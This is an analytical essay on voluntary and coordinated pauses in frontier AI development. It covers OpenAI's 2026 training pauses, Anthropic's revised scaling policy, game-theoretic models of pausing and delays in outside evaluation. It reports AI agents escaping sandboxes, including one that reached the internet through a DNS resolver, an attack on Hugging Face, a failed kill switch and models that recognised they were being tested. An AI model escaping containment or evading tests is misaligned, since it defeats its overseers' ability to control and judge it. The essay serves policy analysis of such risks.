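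The stops were partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold, and OpenAI moved safety research into the new secure environments first. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to launch a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

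An escape on 20 September prompted the second pause. An agent working on a search task was not supposed to have internet access, but it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. The company said it would resume training after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system with further attacks of its own.

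OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which also describes how its red-teaming agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without internet access.

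OpenAI set the conditions for both restarts and judged whether it had met them. Its posts of 18 August and 1 September name no person or committee that gave permission. The public learned of the second restart three weeks after it happened.

The pauses show that a leading developer will stop valuable work without being ordered to. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. It also acted while its main competitor, Anthropic, carried on. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. This is evidence against the view that voluntary pauses are empty promises.

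Sceptics quoted in 刘's article objected that outsiders could not check the new safeguards, or tell a safety pause from a training run that was going badly. The suspicion that OpenAI paused because training was going badly seems weak here, since the attack on Hugging Face was real and gave the company ample reason to stop. The objection about checking the safeguards is harder to answer, especially after the September escape exposed a gap that the summer's improvements had left open.

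Both pauses followed incidents that would have been embarrassing to ignore, and they lasted 14 and 11 days. No outside party ordered either pause. They are therefore poor evidence of how a developer would respond to a regulator whose judgement it disputed, or to a worrying test result that nobody outside the company had seen. They are also poor evidence of whether a developer would pause for six months if a competitor might take its customers in that time.

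A smaller trigger that OpenAI introduced that summer may prove more useful than either pause. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This still depends on somebody answering the alert. By November the company had automated part of the response, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. When staff order a stop to research work, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

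OpenAI has also proposed reversing the default for training as a whole. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would then stop if evidence of safety were missing, whereas a conventional trigger lets it continue until someone finds evidence of danger. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration. Someone outside the training team would still need to decide whether the documentation was good enough.

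### Bank capital and slow indicators

American banks have had pause triggers judged by outside regulators since 1991, under rules known as prompt corrective action. After a decade in which regulators had often let failing institutions stay open, Congress required them to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund.

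An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital, normally within 45 days. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to place it in receivership or conservatorship, unless they document why another course would be better. None of the AI developers' policies comes close to this arrangement, in which the condition is a number, a public authority judges whether it has been met, and the law sets deadlines.

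The rules still did not prevent widespread losses to the insurance fund during the financial crisis, according to a 2011 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never been through the process.

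The main problem was that the rules relied on a bank's reported capital, which falls only after the bank has recognised its losses, often years after it made the bad loans. The auditors found that earnings, asset quality, and heavy lending to a single sector gave earlier warning, and they recommended that regulators consider additional triggers tied to unsafe practices. The record of failed banks understates the value of the rules, because it leaves out any bank that raised capital in time to avoid triggering them. But for the banks that went on to fail, the trigger usually came too late to prevent losses to the deposit insurance fund.

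Silicon Valley Bank failed without any useful warning from the capital trigger. At the end of 2022, its parent company's main capital ratio was about 12%, and a bank needed only 6.5% to be in the top category. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its entire equity, but the accounting rules left them out of the ratio.

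On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Even if the capital trigger had been activated on the day of the announcement, the bank would have closed long before the 45-day deadline for writing a plan.

A trigger is useful only if its indicator changes early enough to leave time for the response. Silicon Valley Bank was above its minimum capital ratio shortly before it collapsed, and an AI capability threshold can fail in the same way. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, its threshold for halting development, and Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The models that carried out the attack had therefore been rated below that threshold. Either OpenAI had set the threshold too high to prevent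 such an attack, or it had underestimated the models in its tests.

A model's attempts to leave its test environment and unexplained network connections would give faster warning than a formal finding about capability. They would also produce more false alarms, so they are better suited to triggering short pauses that disrupt little work than to stopping a company's largest training run for months.

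## Commitments that depend on rival developers

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show whether a developer would stop for months while a competitor carried on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, had already dropped the pledge to pause and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

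The recommendations and Anthropic's own plan differ most for a model that could automate AI research. The recommendations call for a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee could use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, log and monitor its critical development work, test the model's alignment and publish what it finds. It could carry out this entire plan without making the model safe.

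The old pledge had exceptions too. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, therefore call all the earlier commitments conditional in principle.

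Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if a rival was careless. The rewritten policy starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if Anthropic's rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old exception applied only when someone else had reached the threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now get there first.

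Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not settle whether they had crossed a threshold. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund give a further reason: a company facing a costly pause at a threshold has an incentive not to admit that it has crossed it.

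### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three competitor-contingent commitments, which bind a developer only while its rivals are behind or behave in a stated way. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly models that could double the pace of AI progress.

One of Anthropic's commitments applies when it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Clear evidence about competitors will be hard to get, because it concerns models that they have not released and may not have mentioned.

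Another commitment applies when competitors have strong safety measures. It takes effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay its own highly capable models until it can. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless, or is so secretive that Anthropic lacks this evidence.

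The last scenario, "general upleveling", applies when one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay anything. For example, if OpenAI's automatic shutdown of training runs were better than anything Anthropic had, Anthropic would have to try to build an equivalent. This scenario requires the least of Anthropic and will probably arise most often, since companies like to advertise their safeguards.

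Neither duty to delay covers a close race against rivals whose safety nobody can confirm, which is when a pause would be most valuable. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Since both duties require positive evidence, the company is free to continue when it has none. If its rivals published nothing about their safeguards for 180 days, the second duty would probably never take effect.

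Under a separate rule, if Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve the analysis. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, although no outside authority can reject it.

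### Later versions and the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The three scenarios and their duties are unchanged. In April, the company added that it could pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic said this had always been true, and the addition creates no new duty.

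The definition of "highly capable" has changed more. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It now covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The definition is also met if the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to double, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally made AI development nine times more effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective. AI doesn't count if it only keeps progress steady while other sources of improvement slow down, however much work it does.

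According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had found it plausible that models from mid-July had already done so.

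Anthropic may therefore soon have the kind of model Appendix A covers, and whether it must delay depends on its rivals. OpenAI's Astra can attack well-protected systems without help, so it is hard to claim clear evidence that no other developer is close. OpenAI's agents escaped in July and September, so it is equally hard to claim that every close rival has contained the risk. Neither duty to delay is likely to apply. The filing said only that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications".

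Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November. The pause need not stop training or internal use, and it came three weeks after the date on Mythos 5.2's safety documentation, so Anthropic will lose little by it at first. It still shows that a company can act alone when its policy does not require it to.

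### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework sets four conditions for relaxing safeguards after a rival releases a less protected model. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, but the clause takes effect only after a rival's release, which outsiders can see.

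Google DeepMind's clause is broader and requires neither an unsafe release by a rival nor a public announcement. Since February 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework has described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would do little for society unless every relevant developer adopted them. Whether Google adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic made much of the same argument a year later. Google's version drew far less controversy, perhaps because Google had never seemed to promise more.

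The three policies could weaken one another. If a fourth company releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, OpenAI may relax some of its own, and Google can then cite both companies to justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic is also no longer bound to match its competitors, because one of them cannot make a strong case for safety. Of the clauses described here, only Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards at similar cost would reliably raise standards.

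### Whether pausing alone raises the risk

Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that a careful company that paused alone could leave the world less safe. It reasons that total risk depends on every developer, so the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Total risk depends on every developer, but how it does so varies by type of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose the least protected model, so one company's caution achieves little once an equally capable unprotected model is available. The risk of accidents, by contrast, accumulates across developers. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If one of them pauses, it falls to 7.8%. To cancel that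 benefit, the pause would have to raise the risk at each of the other four from 2% to about 2.5%. It might do so if they rushed to exploit the gap, but that claim needs separate support.

A developer can pause without losing its lead if the pause is short enough. A company six months ahead can stop for three months and still be ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads rests on this reasoning. The company that benefits from a rival's pause is also not always the least careful one. When OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, Anthropic carried on, and Anthropic's safety framework had scored highest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

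The argument also leaves out how others would respond. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar mechanism, the "Race to the Top", in which companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. If this works as well as Amodei claims, a pause might spread too.

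Anthropic could reply that a rival can copy a published framework cheaply, while a six-month pause could cost that rival billions. That is probably right, but it means that competition for staff and customers is least effective at promoting the most expensive safety measures.

Another problem is that any developer can use the argument. Each company may sincerely believe that it is more careful than the others, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop. The least careful company would be wrong, but it would probably not know it.

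The argument is strongest against a long pause by one developer to prevent misuse when rivals have equally capable models, and much weaker against a short pause to fix a company's own security. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argues that a global, enforced pause could reduce risk significantly, but that the effects of a pause in the West alone would be more ambiguous. For instance, if factories kept making chips during the pause, developers would have far more computing power when they resumed.

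### The dispute over the broken promise

A company can be right to abandon a promise and still have misled people by making it. Mowshowitz accepts that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but argues that people had relied on the old pledge and that Anthropic had benefited from their trust. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it.

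Karnofsky, the early promoter of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also debated Karnofsky's 2024 paper, which promised delays "if needed" without mentioning rivals but warned elsewhere that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone. The wording supports Karnofsky on what Anthropic was formally free to do, but Habryka's account, if accurate, supports the critics on what Anthropic's staff led people to expect.

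Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that the company misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026, and that the new commitments still carry some weight, especially those on transparency. Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but came to think the change was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

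On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from both safety researchers and advocates of faster AI development. That breadth shows how much trust Anthropic had lost, but it is not evidence on whether a lone pause would reduce risk, and the signatories may well disagree about that.

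In his essay of 30 November, Amodei restates Anthropic's position. He wants to slow AI development but considers stopping it "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The halt to general releases could meet that condition if it lasts.

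### A two-player example

Suppose two equally advanced companies each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit and safety.

Let p be the probability that the other company pauses. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is at least as good when

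4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3

Both companies would be better off if both paused, but a company that thinks there is only an even chance of the other pausing should race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company mainly needs assurance that the other will pause. A joint pause is harder to reach with more rivals. If a pause works only when four rivals all join, and they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to join for there to be a two-thirds chance that all four do.

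Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pausing for any probability p that the other company pauses. Each company should therefore race even if it is certain that the other will pause. Both end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances no longer help. Much of the disagreement about lone pauses is about whether AI companies value a sole lead more than a shared pause.

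A pause that lasts for months can work even in the second case, because a company can respond when it notices that its rival is racing. Suppose the payoffs, including the 5, are per month. The companies agree to pause for six months, but one of them may never really stop. The other notices after d months and starts racing too. The cheat gets 5 a month until then and 2 a month afterwards, while two companies that keep their word get 24 each over the six months. Pausing is at least as good as racing from the start if

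p ≥ 2d / (12 − d), for delays of up to four months

| Delay in noticing | Cheat's total | Honest company's total | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 | 10 | 18% |
| 2 months | 18 | 8 | 40% |
| 3 months | 21 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 months | 24 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 months | 27 | 2 | No amount is enough |

The pause is worth trying even with a rival that probably won't keep its word, if cheating can be detected quickly. When detection takes more than four months, a developer gains more by cheating than by pausing honestly.

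The table assumes that a company cheats from the start. If both companies know that the pause will end after six months, and cheating takes a month to notice, one of them can honor the pause for five months and race in the sixth. It gets 25 instead of 24, and the other notices too late to respond. The other company can expect this, so it has a reason to leave even earlier. A pause that ends when the companies meet a safety condition is less vulnerable, because nobody knows which month will be the last.

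Developers may not learn for a long time that a rival has resumed training. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI broke no agreement when it resumed training in October, but it said nothing about the restart for three weeks, twice as long as the pause had lasted.

### Coordinated pausing

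Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to stop together in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
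5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions of the pause. In the weakest, companies pause voluntarily and face only public pressure if they don't. They could instead sign an agreement to pause, or all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. In the strongest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

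OpenAI's handling of Astra resembled the first two steps, but without an agreement its announcement gave competitors information and no obligation.

Checking that everyone has stopped is difficult under any of the four versions. An inspector could look at electricity use, computing records or the data centre itself, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. A developer might also claim its work is unrelated to the dangerous capability, so the companies would have to agree in advance on what counts as related, which is easier for a biology model than for a general one.

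Competition law is also a problem, because an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel, and good intentions may not protect the companies involved. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger public safety. That case does not settle whether companies could agree to pause, because a pause to fix a specific danger differs from a rule against competing on price, but a company's lawyers would certainly raise it. Separate voluntary pauses carry less legal risk than an agreement, and a pause required by law carries the least. Companies could start the two voluntary options soonest, but separate pauses are the weakest option and an agreement is the most exposed to a lawsuit.

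### The July letter and the September calls

By mid-2026 much of the industry wanted governments to solve these problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers to agree, with rules on what starts and ends it and who oversees it. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

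On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to agree on than a pause now. The tools would also make it faster to detect cheating on a slowdown.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

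When AI companies publicly endorse a slowdown, each should become somewhat more confident that the others would join a pause, but not much more, because they give up nothing by endorsing a slowdown until one begins. In November Amodei set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would gain from rules that kept newcomers out, but it applies less to limits that bind those companies first.

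China's participation may be harder to get. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that Anthropic's June proposal would require both the United States and China to take part, and treats the proposal as part of the company's long-term positioning. Under Amodei's plan, China would coordinate while the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, which the Chinese government could see as a request to stay behind in AI.

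### Two earlier moratoria

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it was stopping nuclear tests, having just finished a large series. The United States and Britain went on testing through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September. Its pause did not directly stop the others, but it added to the pressure for talks, which opened in Geneva on 31 October. By early November all three countries had stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections.

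This joint moratorium lasted almost three years. In 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, a commitment that depended on its rivals' behavior much like those in AI policies. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests among other reasons, and it began two days later. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever made.

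The Americans knew at once that the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. They resumed small underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had prepared its tests while the moratorium was still in force. The delay in the two-player example should therefore run until the honest side has caught up, which may be months after it notices the violation. An AI company that had moved its staff and computers to other work during a pause would face a similar delay.

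Biologists had more success in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their concerns included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause cancer. According to the organisers, all scientists observed the moratorium. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

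The biologists' pause was easier to keep. It covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, and scientists had a conference planned where they could agree on how to resume. Few laboratories had mastered the methods, and most depended on public grants. A scientist who cheated could hardly publish the results, so secret work brought little reward, but an AI developer can profit from a secretly trained model without explaining how or when it was made.

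## Handing a model to outside evaluators

If several developers agree to pause or promise the same safeguards, someone outside each company has to check that they have kept their word. This requires an evaluation handoff, in which a developer gives a model, or evidence about it, to an outside party whose judgement should affect what happens next.

Handoffs to outside evaluators differ in what the evaluator receives, when it receives it, how long it has, and whether its verdict can stop anything. A developer can call a model "independently tested" without specifying any of these. The phrase could mean that an institute studied the model's full reasoning for three months and had the power to block its release, or that an institute spent a weekend sending questions to a product that would go on sale on Monday whatever the institute found.

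### When the review takes place

Before training, an evaluator has no model to test and can judge only the developer's plans, the developer's security and how earlier models behaved. However, a review at this stage could prevent a dangerous model from being created, which no later review could do. OpenAI's proposal that developers document safety before each reinforcement learning run would give outside evaluators something to examine at this point, if developers chose to share it.

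A review before internal use takes place after the model exists but before the company's staff start using it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review in the weeks before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. The gap between internal use and release can also be long. In July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model, which it called "Model 2", only internally.

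Reviews before release mainly protect the public from misuse, and they are the last chance to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. After release, a review can still persuade a company to restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but otherwise it mostly helps with the next model. For example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models that Anthropic had deployed that summer, and METR's review of the report appeared in late October.

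METR (2026) argues for periodic reviews of a whole company rather than reviews of a single model at its public release. It piloted this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Periodic reviews suit dangers that arise inside a company, because these can occur before a model is released. They are a poor substitute for testing a model before a developer publishes its weights, since the next scheduled review may come after publication, which cannot be undone.

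### How long testers get before a release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. GPT-4 had been tested for about six months, and one person who tested it said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. METR wrote that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

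Short tests are also a problem when a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. Its outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic reported this openly and released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the early version.

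METR had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September 2026 (METR, 2026). METR could see the model's reasoning but used its access for only a small number of tests. Its preliminary assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work. It could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final wording.

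Ten business days is better than the worst cases reported in 2025, but the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models suggests at least 20 for most evaluations. Government institutes have usually disclosed less about how much time they had. When the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, they noted that they had limited time and resources. The 30 days in the American executive order are a maximum, and developers don't have to grant them.

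These figures are too few to show whether testing time has recovered since 2025. Evaluators can see more than they could then, but this helps only partly, because they also need more time to study the extra evidence.

### Anthropic's external review clause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains a detailed procedure for a handoff of evidence. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on its released models and on any internal models that pose significant additional risks. The procedure has five steps:

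1. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other employees criticise it.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide what to do about development and release.
3. They promptly send the report and their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
4. Within a week of that, an outside reviewer receives the report, with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights.
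5. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

The reviewer may finish 37 days after the board received the report, and even longer after the chief executive's decision. The board doesn't have to wait for the reviewer either. Anthropic said it would try to move towards completing the external review before the board's, and might require this later. During the review, customers keep using the released models that the report covers.

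The models would stay in use whether the evaluator did nothing for 180 days or objected on day 30. Because Anthropic's plan doesn't depend on the evaluator, the company is protected from a slow one, but the review adds protection only if it changes somebody's mind.

The clause requires external review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for such models, so a mandatory review may come soon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists later changes to the rules on redaction and review.

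The rules on who may review are stricter than those on timing. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic staff. Reviewers can publish any concern, including one about Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

Anthropic has submitted several reports to METR without being obliged to. One, dated 11 February, was about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR took 29 days to review it (METR, 2026), and by then the model had been on sale for five weeks.

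A harsher review came on 8 May, when METR (2026) published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR expected at the time that Anthropic would change the public report. A critical review can evidently improve a company's reasoning, but the policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything while it rewrote the argument.

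Anthropic's August risk report described its models as of 15 July. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's view of one part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to say that misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

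The outside evaluators called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

A verdict that models are safe because their capabilities are limited goes out of date quickly. If strong safeguards had made the July models safe, they might have protected later models too. Limited capability offers no such assurance, and by 20 October Anthropic had already introduced Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

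| What METR reviewed | Date of the evidence | Date of publication | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 |
| AI agents inside four companies | Up to 16 March | 19 May | 64 |
| February risk report, automated research | February | 8 May | At least 69 |
| August risk report, misalignment | 15 July | 20 October | 97 |
| August risk report, automated research | 15 July | 5 November | 113 |

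The dates are not strictly comparable, because the first and third rows start from a report and the others from the period it describes. METR was also not responsible for the whole delay, since Anthropic took between 17 and 47 days to produce its August report, depending on when in the month it finished. The last row is worrying because METR found it plausible in that review that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public heard of this 113 days later, which makes an early warning much less useful.

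### More access and more redactions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reports that six evaluators had begun working inside the company and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. Anthropic had a veto over the October review but did not use it. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can still require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings.

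The new arrangement soon produced faster results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, so it described conditions at most five weeks old. An evaluator inside the company can study current conditions without waiting for a report on what happened in July.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also want such redactions. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Even so, readers had to take a good deal of the much deeper November assessment on trust, although they had been able to see all of METR's reasoning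 in the lightweight October review.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verdicts alone are not enough. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. This argument is persuasive for research on methods, but less helpful when a decision is due next week, because outside scientists also need time to read the evidence.

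*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's rules for reviewers cover the closest relationships but not friendships or a shared building. The lack of authority is a more serious problem than these ties, because METR could move offices but could not give itself a right of access to Anthropic.

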